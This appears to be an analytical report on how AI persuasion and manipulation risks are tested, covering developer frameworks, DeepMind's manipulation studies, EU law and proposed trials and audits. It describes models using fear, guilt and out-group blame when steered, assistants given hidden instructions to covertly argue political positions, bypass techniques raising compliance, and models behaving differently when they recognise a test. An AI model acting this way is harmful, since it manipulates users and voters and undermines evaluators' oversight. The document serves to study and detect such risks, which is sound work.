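Before releasing a new model, AI developers test it for dangerous capabilities and publish the results in a document usually called a system card. When these tests cover persuasion, they mostly measure one conversation or examine what the model writes, so they suit Ruth's email better than Daniel's two months with a feed and an assistant.

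### OpenAI's tests and its 2025 decision

In December 2023 OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which set out how it would test models for severe risks. Persuasion was one of four categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in each category, and promised not to release a model that still rated high after safeguards.

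The company's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes two survey experiments under this framework. In the first, participants read AI-written articles or talked to a chatbot about political topics, and OpenAI compared the effects with those of articles by professional writers. The AI was no more persuasive than the writers overall but did better in three of twelve comparisons, and OpenAI rated its text as medium risk. The second experiment tested GPT-4o's voice on more than 3,800 people in US states without a competitive Senate race. The AI's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human clips on people's hypothetical party preference, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. A week later, the AI's effects were close to zero. Developers rarely check whether an effect lasts, as OpenAI did here, but a week is too short to show much about the effects of a campaign of several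 months.

Later tests needed fewer people. OpenAI tested its o1 model on posts from a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Human raters scored how persuasive the model's replies were, and the replies scored higher than roughly 80% to 90% of those written by people. This measures whether an argument impresses a rater, who may not hold the opinion in question and does not have to change it. Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024) came closer to measuring persuasion by asking people how much they agreed with a claim before and after they read an argument, but it tested only one written message.

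In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would instead rely on its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, on limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and on investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

OpenAI says persuasion does not fit the new criteria for inclusion in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The risk must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI does not specify which criteria persuasion fails. It adds that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards and laws for labelling AI-generated content.

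Under this definition, a stolen election would count only if it led to deaths or losses on that scale. The requirement that harm be measurable is a more convincing reason to leave persuasion out, since no existing test can predict a model's effect on an election. It is less clear whether the last criterion rules persuasion out, because voters can change their minds before polling day, but a result is very hard to reverse afterwards, as Romania found.

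At the time, Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told *Fortune* that downgrading deception was a mistake when language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution argued that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for some groups, such as children and people under authoritarian governments.

The new approach also has a gap that tests before release could partly fill. Investigating misuse catches only operators who are already active and who use the company's own service. It does not show how persuasive the next model will be, and a company is unlikely to investigate a political slant it introduced itself. But finding and closing influence operations reduces exposure, which OpenAI's earlier tests did not measure. Given how much exposure matters, this may protect voters more than another survey experiment would.

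### DeepMind's nine studies

Google DeepMind has moved in the opposite direction. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies, which covered public policy, personal finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave their position on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then turned over information cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. Under explicit steering, Gemini was instructed to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Under non-explicit steering, its instructions didn't mention such techniques, and it was told not to deceive people or invent information.

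In the policy studies, participants considered a national issue, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health studies they chose between two food supplements. Participants could then sign a petition, give part of their bonus to a civic group, invest a bonus in their chosen funds, pay for a trial of a supplement or ask to speak to an adviser. The organisations, funds and supplements were fictional, but participants learned this only afterwards.

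The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the promoted side moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, and as flipped if someone opposed to that side crossed the midpoint. The table gives the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the published counts.

| Outcome | Information cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
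|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: agreed to donate | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
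| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini was clearly more persuasive than the cards on policy and finance. On health it often was not, and it strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did under non-explicit steering. Akbulut and colleagues report these comparisons as odds ratios, which can look larger than the differences in the table. For example, the odds ratio for flipped policy beliefs under explicit steering is 2.10, but the share of people who flipped was about 1.5 times as large with Gemini as with the cards.

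The researchers' count of flips also leaves out how far people moved. It includes someone who goes from 49 to 51 but not someone who goes from 5 to 49.

The results are hard to compare with those of other experiments because the cards were one-sided too. The study therefore measures how much more persuasive Gemini was than another persuasive message. A neutral comparison group, like the one that chatted about gardening in the rail example, would have shown Gemini's total effect. The health cards imitated reviews by people who had tried the supplements, and they persuaded far more people than the finance cards did. Gemini may have looked weak on health partly because those cards were unusually good. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training made it more cautious.

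Measuring behaviour is one of the study's strengths, but the policy outcomes also depend on opinion. Participants saw only a petition that matched their final view, and a signature counted only if it supported the side that Gemini or the cards had promoted. Gemini could therefore get more signatures just by persuading more people, without making anyone more willing to act.

Outcomes in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to commit themselves on policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. These comparisons pooled the steering conditions, so they show that people in different countries respond differently to the whole procedure, but not that Gemini's advantage over the cards differs by country. Still, the result is reason to doubt that a test on British volunteers predicts what would happen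 in an Indian election.

### More manipulation without more persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues also measured propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. They used another language model to search Gemini's replies in the policy studies for eight tactics, including false urgency, pressure to conform and blaming an out-group. At least one appeared in 8.8% of replies under non-explicit steering and in 30.3% under explicit steering.

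Gemini used manipulative tactics in more than three times as many replies under one kind of steering as under the other. Efficacy, or how far people's beliefs or behaviour moved, hardly changed, and none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly. A developer that measured only propensity, or how often the model used such tactics, would have concluded that one version was far more dangerous.

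However, the study cannot rule out a moderate benefit from manipulation. Each group contained a little over 500 people who could flip on policy, so the difference of about 4 percentage points has an uncertainty interval from roughly −3 to 10. In the published counts, explicit steering also did clearly better on three of the other outcomes. It strengthened more beliefs about finance and health, and flipped more beliefs about health. The researchers did not count tactics in those conversations because they had checked the counting model only on policy. The evidence therefore supports their conclusion that propensity does not *consistently* predict efficacy, but not the stronger claim that the two are unrelated.

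People were less likely to move towards Gemini's side when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on their sources of information. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. Gemini may also have appealed to guilt in response to people who were already resisting.

Counting tactics is itself unreliable. The counting model was correct on about 95% of clear examples, but it agreed with lay raters on only 57% of difficult ones. When experts labelled a small sample, they agreed with the model only slightly more often than chance, and with the lay raters no more often than chance.

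A model with a low propensity score may still sway voters. Chatbots have persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, which a model could do without using any of the eight tactics.

### From the results to Google's threshold

Google uses tests like these to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its list of Critical Capability Levels, which are capabilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls this level exploratory. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations, and if severe harm could reasonably be expected to result.

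Google also sets a lower alert threshold, meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. If a model crosses the threshold, staff and outside experts assess how close it is to that level and plan a response. They may add safeguards, or raise the alert threshold if they judge the model is still far from critical.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one such assessment, with 610 participants in the UK. In it, 421 people talked to a model that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative tactics it could use, while 189 saw cards instead. Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than the cards on most measures, but not significantly more persuasive than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did use manipulative tactics more often. Google concluded that the model was not near the alert threshold, basing this mainly on how persuasive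 the model was because its framework focuses on outcomes.

That conclusion is hard to check because the report does not give the threshold's value. The comparison with the older model was also imprecise. If half of the 421 people talked to each model, an outcome that occurred in about half of them would have to differ by nearly 10 percentage points between the two groups to be statistically significant. Several generations of models could each improve by less than that without any of them appearing significantly more persuasive than the last. The comparison with the cards should eventually reveal such a trend, but only if Google keeps the cards and the method the same.

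The test also covers much less than the definition does. "Severe scale" depends on how many people a model reaches, and the definition refers to change "over the course of interactions". In the experiment, paid participants each had one conversation and answered questions straight afterwards.

Google recommends moderate security for models at this level, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI likewise gives high priority only to harm that is immediate or impossible to remedy. Both companies therefore give lower priority to slow harm, which is the kind sustained influence would cause. Slow harm leaves time to respond only if someone notices it.

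An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the 2026 version as an improvement but criticises it for relying on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. Other companies also test for manipulation, including xAI, whose *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists it with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction as one of three dangerous capabilities the company assesses.

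### Comparing models from different companies

A developer usually compares a new model with its earlier ones, using its own questions and comparison group, so the results cannot show whether Gemini is more persuasive than Claude or Grok. The 2026 benchmark by Chen, Kalla and Le avoids this problem by testing several companies' models in the same experiment and comparing them all with a human advocate's video.

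The video is a useful baseline because campaigns already use such material. An election official can interpret a comparison with it more easily than an odds ratio relative to a set of cards.

Ranking the models is harder. Researchers need about 9,800 people per model to reliably detect a difference of 2 percentage points between two models on an evenly split yes-or-no question. A ranking can also go out of date when an update makes an existing model more persuasive, as happened with GPT-4o. The benchmark has the same limits as other paid surveys.

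### Tests without human participants

Large human experiments are slow and expensive, so developers also use automated tests. The simplest check whether a model will attempt harmful persuasion. In *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), Kowal, Timm and colleagues told models to persuade a simulated person of various claims, including conspiracy theories and clearly harmful ideas. A separate model judged whether each reply was an attempt to persuade. Many models often complied, and techniques for bypassing safeguards made some comply more often.

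The score measures willingness, so a model that argues badly for a conspiracy theory can do worse on the test than one that refuses but could argue well. PersuSafety, another test of this kind, examines whether models reject unethical persuasion tasks and how outside pressure affects them. Outside testers gave Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects including extremism and harm to democracy, and Google DeepMind reports that few of the replies were overtly harmful.

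Such tests are poorly suited to elections because most political persuasion is legitimate. A request for arguments in favour of a rail line is harmless, and a model should answer it. The harm in Daniel's case comes from a hidden instruction that applies to thousands of conversations, none of which would look objectionable on its own.

Other tests have two models talk to each other. OpenAI used one called MakeMePay, in which a model playing a con artist tries to get money from another model that has just received $100. In MakeMeSay, a model tries to get its partner to say a secret word without the partner guessing it. The score is how often the first model succeeds. Success shows some strategic skill, but the target is a language model with no need for money and no political loyalties.

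DeepMind tested Gemini in both simulated and real conversations, which is a rare comparison. For the simulations, the researchers had a model play the participant and varied how much it knew and how strongly it resisted advice. Manipulative tactics appeared in 64.5% of Gemini's replies under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, in both cases more than twice the rate with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think this is because simulated participants behave differently from real ones. When they asked Gemini only to help the simulated person reach a decision, which is closer to how most people use an assistant, the rate was 1.9%. This figure is a better guide to what a model does without instructions to persuade.

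A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this problem in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The same problem could make a model appear less manipulative or less capable in a persuasion test than it would be in ordinary use.

### What European law requires

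Several European Union rules cover manipulation, but none prescribes a particular experiment. Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, or that exploit their vulnerabilities. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only when a practice causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

This condition would make the ban hard to apply to Daniel's assistant. A regulator would have to show that a true remark about petrol was manipulative, that it distorted his decision and that significant harm was likely. Even if the assistant changed the result of the referendum, its effect on any one voter might be tiny.

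The condition is also hard to test before release because researchers cannot ethically cause significant harm to participants, so DeepMind measures smaller changes in belief and behaviour. It also treats manipulation as harmful in itself because it interferes with people's ability to reason, even when it fails to change their minds.

Developers have more to assess in advance under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. Its definition includes distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, including through long conversations and influence that people cannot detect. This describes sustained influence much better than OpenAI's criteria do. OpenAI has signed the code, so it has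 agreed to assess a risk that its own framework leaves out. Companies can still choose how to test for this risk, and a single-session survey experiment may be enough.

The Digital Services Act applies to feeds, and the European Commission brought its case against TikTok over the Romanian election under this law. Article 34 covers assessing risks, and Article 35 covers reducing them. On 6 November 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken both rules.

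The case concerns what the Commission calls the rabbit hole effect. The more someone interacts with a type of video, the more of it TikTok's For You feed recommends. The Commission is concerned that this can harm people's mental health when the videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that TikTok had identified some of these risks, but that investigators found it had not analysed them properly or introduced suitable safeguards. Officials described the case as the first in which EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

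Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) reports that TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate". The findings are not final, and TikTok can examine the evidence and respond. Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026) notes that the findings also matter for other large platforms with similar feeds. The Commission had already criticised TikTok's infinite scroll and automatic playback in February, and its protection of children in July.

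The finding treats the repeated recommendation of similar videos as a risk, even if each video would be acceptable on its own. The finding does not concern politics, but the Commission could apply the same reasoning to a feed that repeatedly favours one side of a referendum. It would judge whether the company had assessed and reduced the risk, and would not need to estimate how many votes the feed had changed.

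The table compares the tests of AI models. "Exposure" means that a test measures how many people a persuasive model would reach outside a paid survey.

| Test | Repetition | Exposure | Durability | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o experiments | No | No | One week, for voice | No |
| Chen and colleagues' 2025 framework | No | Partly, through the cost of recruiting people | Five weeks | No |
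| DeepMind's nine studies | No | No | No | Petitions, donations, investments and requests for advice |
| Google's release test for Gemini 3 Pro | No | No | No | Petitions and donations |
| Tests of willingness to persuade | No | No | No | No |
| Conversations between two models | Several turns in one conversation | No | No | Simulated payments only |

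## What an informative evaluation has to measure

An evaluation of persuasion risk is useful if its result could change a decision. A developer has to decide whether to release a model, and with what safeguards. A regulator may have to decide whether a company is steering its users, and an election authority may have to decide whether to warn the public about a network of fake accounts. Knowing that a model can shift opinions by 12 points in a survey is not enough to make any of these decisions.

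The developer could start by fixing the largest effect it would accept, because without that figure nobody can tell whether "no detectable effect" is good news. Suppose it will hold a model back if a hidden instruction could change the margin of a referendum by half a percentage point. In the rail referendum, converting 1% of the assistant's users who opposed the line changed the margin by 0.3 points, so a half-point change would require converting about 1.7% of them. The evaluation therefore has to be able to distinguish a conversion rate of 1.7% from zero. The half-point limit is a political judgement, and another developer might choose differently.

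The most important measurements depend on who controls the exposure. A platform owner can read the exposure rate from its own logs, so the main unknown is how months of a tilted feed affect opinions. For a chatbot provider, the main unknowns are how often users raise a subject and how much a passing remark from the chatbot affects their opinions. For an outside operator, the main unknown is how many real people see its posts, and for a campaign, it is the cost of persuading each voter.

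| Quantity | How to measure it | Matters most for |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rate in ordinary use | Logs of what people see when nobody directs them to the subject | Chatbot providers, outside operators |
| Number of doses | Contacts per person, including how unevenly they fall | Everyone |
| Efficacy | Difference from a neutral control group and from a realistic alternative | Chatbot providers, campaigns |
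| Accumulation | Random assignment to different numbers of doses | Platform owners, chatbot providers |
| Durability | A second survey after a gap as long as the one before polling day | Everyone |
| Behaviour | Votes with real stakes, petitions, donations, turnout | Everyone |
| Gain from memory and personalisation | Random assignment of each feature | Chatbot providers |
| Detection and abandonment | Ratings of bias, and continued use once payments stop | Chatbot providers, platform owners |
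| Savings in cost and labour | Money and hours needed with and without the model | Outside operators, campaigns |

### Measuring each quantity

Exposure is hard to predict without watching people use the product. While designing their experiment on basic income, Velez and colleagues gave the assistant the hidden instruction and replayed 100 opening messages from real conversations. It raised the subject in response to 23% to 30% of them. In live use, it did so in 3.4% of conversations. Part of the gap may be because the replayed messages came from weeks when the researchers were paying people to do tasks such as looking up economic data. Developers of popular assistants have better data, because they already hold records of people using the assistants without assigned tasks.

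An evaluation should also test both sides of an issue. Arguments for basic income fitted into everyday conversations more easily than arguments against it. Participants whose assistant favoured the policy averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for those whose assistant opposed it. The estimated effects on opinion were 0.057 and 0.022 SD respectively. A developer that tested only the assistant favouring the policy could therefore have estimated an effect more than twice as large as one that tested only the assistant opposing it.

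The right comparison for measuring efficacy depends on the decision. An evaluation for a release decision should compare the new model with the best available one, because withholding it protects voters very little if anyone can already download a model that persuades equally well. A campaign would compare the model with its own advertisements. Both comparisons also need a neutral control group, which Google DeepMind's manipulation studies lacked.

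To measure whether the effects of repeated arguments accumulate, researchers need to randomise how many arguments people hear. People who hear eight arguments in ordinary use probably talk about politics or money more than people who hear one, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of the arguments with the differences between the people. Researchers can't decide how often someone raises a relevant topic, but they can set a random limit on how many of those occasions the assistant may use to make an argument. They should also keep the time between the last argument and the measurement the same in every group. Otherwise a group that hears more arguments will usually have heard one more recently, and its larger effect could reflect less fading rather than accumulation.

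Estimates of how long persuasion lasts depend on how opinion is measured. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot's effect on an index of three immigration questions fell from 0.363 to 0.206 scale points after five weeks, so 57% of it remained. On a yes-or-no version of one of those questions, only about 38% of the effect remained. Because votes are also discrete choices, the second figure is probably the better guide to effects on elections, although it is noisier.

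Velez and colleagues cancelled a follow-up survey that would have measured how much of the tiny covert effect, and of the far larger effect of the overt conversation, remained after four weeks.

To measure the gain from memory, researchers must give every group the same instructions and vary only what the assistant can remember. Google DeepMind's five-day study of relationship advice did not quite do this, because its personalised versions also had extra guidance. Akbulut and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of 0.30 SD, which required 380 people per group. Detecting a difference as small as the covert effect on basic income would require about 78 times as many people.

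Measuring savings in labour requires a different kind of experiment. Researchers could randomly give some teams an AI model, ask all teams to prepare the same mock influence campaign in a closed environment, and compare the hours spent, the cost and how persuasive the results are. The value of a saving depends on the operator's other expenses. Chen and colleagues paid $3.68 for each conversation they obtained through Meta ads, and only about 5 cents of that went to running the model. A cheaper model would barely help such a campaign, but it could help an operator whose main expense is paying people to write posts.

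### A complete trial

A single trial could measure everything in the table except the savings in labour. It could use Velez and colleagues' experiment as a template, with a real policy that is not due for a vote.

Participants would use an assistant for four weeks before the researchers assigned them to groups. For the next eight weeks, everyone would have one paid conversation a week on a set subject and otherwise use the assistant as they liked. In all but one group, the assistant would remember earlier conversations.

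| Group | Weeks 1–7 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Neutral conversations | Neutral conversation |
| Covert | Neutral conversations, with a hidden instruction to argue for the policy in ordinary use | The same |
| One early dose | Overt persuasion in week 1, then neutral conversations | Neutral conversation |
| One late dose | Neutral conversations | Overt persuasion |
| Eight doses | Overt persuasion every week | Overt persuasion |
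| Eight doses without memory | Overt persuasion every week | Overt persuasion |
| Advertisements | A campaign advertisement and a neutral conversation every week | The same |

Comparing the covert group with the control group gives the effect of covert persuasion in ordinary use, and the logs give the exposure rate and the number of doses. The difference between eight doses and one late dose shows how much the effect accumulates. Comparing the early dose with the late dose shows how much of the effect fades in seven weeks. The remaining two groups show what memory adds and how eight conversations compare with eight advertisements.

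At the end of week 8, participants would vote on which of two organisations, one on each side of the issue, should receive a large donation from the researchers, or abstain. This gives the trial a polling day with real consequences but keeps it out of an election. In a real US election, researchers can check public records to see whether a participant voted, but not for whom, because ballots are secret.

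After the vote, the researchers would remove the hidden instruction and stop paying people to use the assistant. Irritation with a biased assistant should then show up in the logs. Four weeks later, the researchers would survey participants again to measure how much of the effect had lasted, and then tell them what the trial had been about. Any later survey would mix the fading of the effect with people's reactions to the disclosure.

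Surveys can affect opinions by making people think about an issue every week or guess the purpose of the trial. Researchers could check for this by asking only a random half of each group the weekly questions.

### How many people it takes

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it is real, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

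n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² ≈ 15.7 / δ²

where δ is the effect in SD. The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For an effect of 0.034 SD, the formula gives about 13,600 people per group.

Earlier answers can reduce this number a great deal. Someone who supported basic income in July will probably support it in September, and researchers can subtract the part of each answer that they could have predicted. If earlier answers explain a share R² of the variance, the required number shrinks to

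n ≈ 15.7 × (1 − R²) / δ²

Velez and colleagues had up to six earlier measurements of each person's view. With 1,154 people in the covert group and 1,412 in the comparison group, their standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate, would have been about 0.040 SD without any adjustment. With adjustment, it was 0.018 SD, which implies an R² of about 0.79. With that R², detecting an effect of 0.034 SD takes roughly 2,900 people per group, more than twice as many as either group had.

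A study detects an effect of about 2.8 standard errors 80% of the time. Velez and colleagues' experiment could therefore reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 SD or more. If the true effect is 0.034 SD, an identical experiment with the usual two-sided test would miss it slightly more than half the time. The one-sided test they registered would detect it about 60% of the time. Their result is strong evidence against a large effect but much weaker evidence about whether the true effect is 0.01 or 0.05 SD.

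Votes are noisier than attitudes. On the yes-or-no question about basic income, the standard error was 1.36 percentage points, so the experiment could reliably detect only shifts of at least 3.8 points. A 3.8-point shift would change the margin in the rail referendum by 1.1 points, more than twice the developer's limit. Detecting a shift of 1.7 points with the same methods would take about 6,700 people in each of the two main groups.

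The other groups can be much smaller, because the trial gives them overt conversations. Suppose 30% of an effect survives each week, so that eight weekly doses have only 1.4 times the effect of one. To detect that much accumulation, researchers would need more than 7,000 people per group with doses of 0.05 SD, but only about 140 with doses of 0.36 SD. Five groups of 400 people could detect differences of about 0.09 SD between any two groups. Researchers would still be assuming that brief covert remarks accumulate in the same way as long conversations.

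In total, the trial needs 15,400 people at the end. If 81% answer the final survey, as they did for Velez and colleagues, about 19,000 would have to start. At that study's rates, each could earn up to $56 during the eight weeks, so the payments could come to a little over $1 million, not counting the first four weeks, the follow-up or the models. A large AI company could easily afford this, unlike most university teams.

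Recruiting participants might be harder than raising the money. If people accepted invitations as rarely as they did in Velez and colleagues' experiment, the trial would need to contact 30 million voters. Those who accept would also differ from the electorate. In the basic income experiment, 52% of participants were registered Democrats and 16% were registered Republicans, compared with 39% and 31% of all voters on the states' registers. A company that recruits among its own users wouldn't need to send mass emails, but its volunteers would still be unrepresentative.

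### Audits as monitoring

A trial can estimate what a hidden instruction would do, but it cannot show whether a company has given one. It also cannot capture effects that spread through friends, newspapers and politicians. The company may also have changed its model or its feed by the time of an election, so the trial's results may no longer apply.

Regular audits can deal with the first and last of these problems. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it. An auditor might ask the same few hundred questions through the ordinary app every day, starting months before an election. Some would be about candidates and others about household budgets or commuting. The auditor would record which political subjects the answers brought up, which side they favoured and which sources they cited. The auditor would also swap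 the parties' names in the questions and compare the answers.

Such audits could be far more sensitive than trials, because a few hundred conversations could expose an instruction whose effect on opinion takes thousands of people to detect. The covert assistant argued its side in about 1.9% of conversations, while the unmodified version made such arguments in about one in 6,000. An auditor who read 500 ordinary conversations from each would expect to find these arguments in about nine from the covert version and probably none from the other. Focusing on conversations that gave the assistant an opening would help further, because the covert version mentioned basic income in 11% of them.

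This assumes the auditor knows to look for basic income. A search across hundreds of political subjects would also turn up harmless changes, since companies often update their models. A provider could hide its steering better by targeting only users with a long history, because an auditor's new accounts have none. Auditors could instead study conversations donated by real users, if enough were willing to share them.

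Evaluating feeds requires sock-puppet audits that follow the same routine for months, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a tilt in the week before the vote is new. Platforms may object to the automated data collection. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* explains that the European Commission found X in breach of the Digital Services Act partly for prohibiting researchers from accessing data independently, including by scraping.

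### Experiments on open platforms

Researchers who want to test a feed's effects over a long period usually need a company's help or a browser extension. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a third option, which is to use open platforms such as the social network Bluesky, where outsiders can build their own feeds, apps and moderation tools. A research team could write two ranking algorithms, randomly assign consenting users to one or the other, and run them for a year without asking the company for permission.

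This would help test how influence accumulates, since the team could vary how long each person used a slanted feed. The team could also assign whole communities to the same feed, which would capture some of the influence friends have on one another. But participants could switch to another feed at any time, and Bluesky users are unlikely to be typical voters. The results would also measure the effect of a researcher's algorithm, which may differ from the effect of TikTok's.

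### Data that only the platforms have

For large commercial platforms, the most useful evidence is often in the company's records. An investigator of Romania's 2024 election would want to know how many times TikTok showed each user a video about Călin Georgescu, whether the video came from an account the user followed or was recommended by the algorithm, and how much of its early engagement came from accounts that TikTok later removed as fake. These records would show what share of real voters saw such videos and how many times they saw them.

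Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives European researchers two ways to get a platform's data. According to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, researchers apply directly to a platform for data that is already public, such as posts. For internal data, a national regulator must vet them first. To pass vetting, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, request only the data they need, study a systemic risk in the EU, and publish their results free of charge.

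A regulator in the country where the platform is based then sends the company a formal request, and the company can ask for changes. Researchers have to specify the data they want without knowing what data the platform holds, a basic difficulty that Goanta and colleagues call a standoff.

So far the procedure has produced very little. One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and was rejected after about 80 working days. The application failed on five of the seven criteria, although two team members had taken part in a pilot for the scheme (DSA Observatory, *If at first you don’t succeed*, 2026). In May 2026 the European Commission was still meeting platforms to prepare for the first requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Regulators had not approved any applications for internal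 data by mid-September, according to a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller (reported in Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026).

Weller also said that researchers had asked for data from the tests that platforms constantly run on their users to compare features. This data could be more valuable than records of posts. A platform that has kept some users on an older ranking for a year has already run a long randomised experiment, and researchers would only need to add a survey or examine what those users did.

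Researchers may soon be able to get data on chatbot use too. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026. Vetted researchers could therefore ask OpenAI what share of European users discussed an election with ChatGPT in the month before it, and how often. The answer would give the exposure rate, if a regulator approves the request in time to be useful.

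### Testing as fast as companies release models

Developers can object that a trial of this kind takes too long. Velez and colleagues began enrolling participants in June 2026 and published their results in late November, which is quick for a field experiment, but by then a developer may have replaced the model it wanted to test.

However, these quantities change at different speeds. A new model can be more persuasive than the last one, but it does not change how quickly people forget an argument and may not make them much more eager to discuss taxes. A developer could measure exposure, durability and accumulation in a long trial once a year, and update efficacy with a short survey experiment on every new model. If the new model were 20% more persuasive in the same conversation, its expected effect in ordinary use would rise by about 20%.

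This shortcut could fail if a new model also found more opportunities to persuade users or if users trusted it more. Exposure can change quickly, since people ask chatbots about politics far more often just before an election. A developer can detect such changes in its logs within days and could then repeat the affected part of the trial. It could also release the new model in stages, keeping a random group of users on the old one for several months, and invite both groups to answer surveys.

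### Ethical limits

A trial realistic enough to inform decisions about elections might also influence an election. Participants can accept that risk for themselves, but not for everyone else affected by the result. If an assistant changed the votes of 1% of 1,422 people, as in the estimate for basic income, it would change about 14 votes, which would be negligible in a statewide California election but might decide a village council election.

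Researchers can avoid most of this danger by choosing a policy that is not on a ballot. If they need a live campaign, they can spread participants over many districts and randomly assign equal numbers to hear arguments for each side, so that the expected effect on the result is zero. The basic income experiment lacked that balance because the assistant argued against each person's existing view and most participants supported the policy. It argued against basic income with 903 people and for it with 519.

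Consent is more awkward, because persuasion is no longer covert if participants know exactly what the assistant is trying to do. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might encounter persuasive information but didn't name the subject, and set up alerts for sensitive or unsafe conversations. In their earlier test about social media, the assistant had to drop its argument if someone expressed distress. Akbulut and colleagues ended each of Google DeepMind's manipulation studies with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood.

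These precautions make trials safer but less like the situations they are meant to predict. Audits and platform records are the only acceptable evidence on some questions, such as what happens when an assistant favours one candidate in the last week of a close campaign.

### Checking the shortcuts

Cheap automated tests avoid both the delay and the ethical problems, but they are useful only if they predict what happens to people, and some do not. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that people's judgments of how persuasive a message is have little relation to how much it changes opinions. DeepMind's count of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict their effect either. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that such a count could serve as a pre-release test if researchers found a strong link between the count and the effect.

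Velez and colleagues used another shortcut to estimate whether open persuasion would annoy users. They had a model trained on human preferences score pairs of replies to the same 437 messages, with one covert and one openly persuasive reply in each pair. The covert reply scored higher in 67% of pairs. That fits the idea that users dislike forceful persuasion, but the researchers did not test whether these scores predict who stops using an assistant.

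To check a shortcut, a developer would have to apply it to a range of models whose effects on people have already been measured, and see whether it ranks them in the same order as those measurements. Four or five models would not be enough, because a useless shortcut could rank them correctly by luck. The developer would also need to repeat the check whenever it used the shortcut in training, since a model can learn to score well without becoming any less persuasive. Until a shortcut has passed this check, a bad score is a good reason to run a trial, but the developer would still need to run one when a model scores well.
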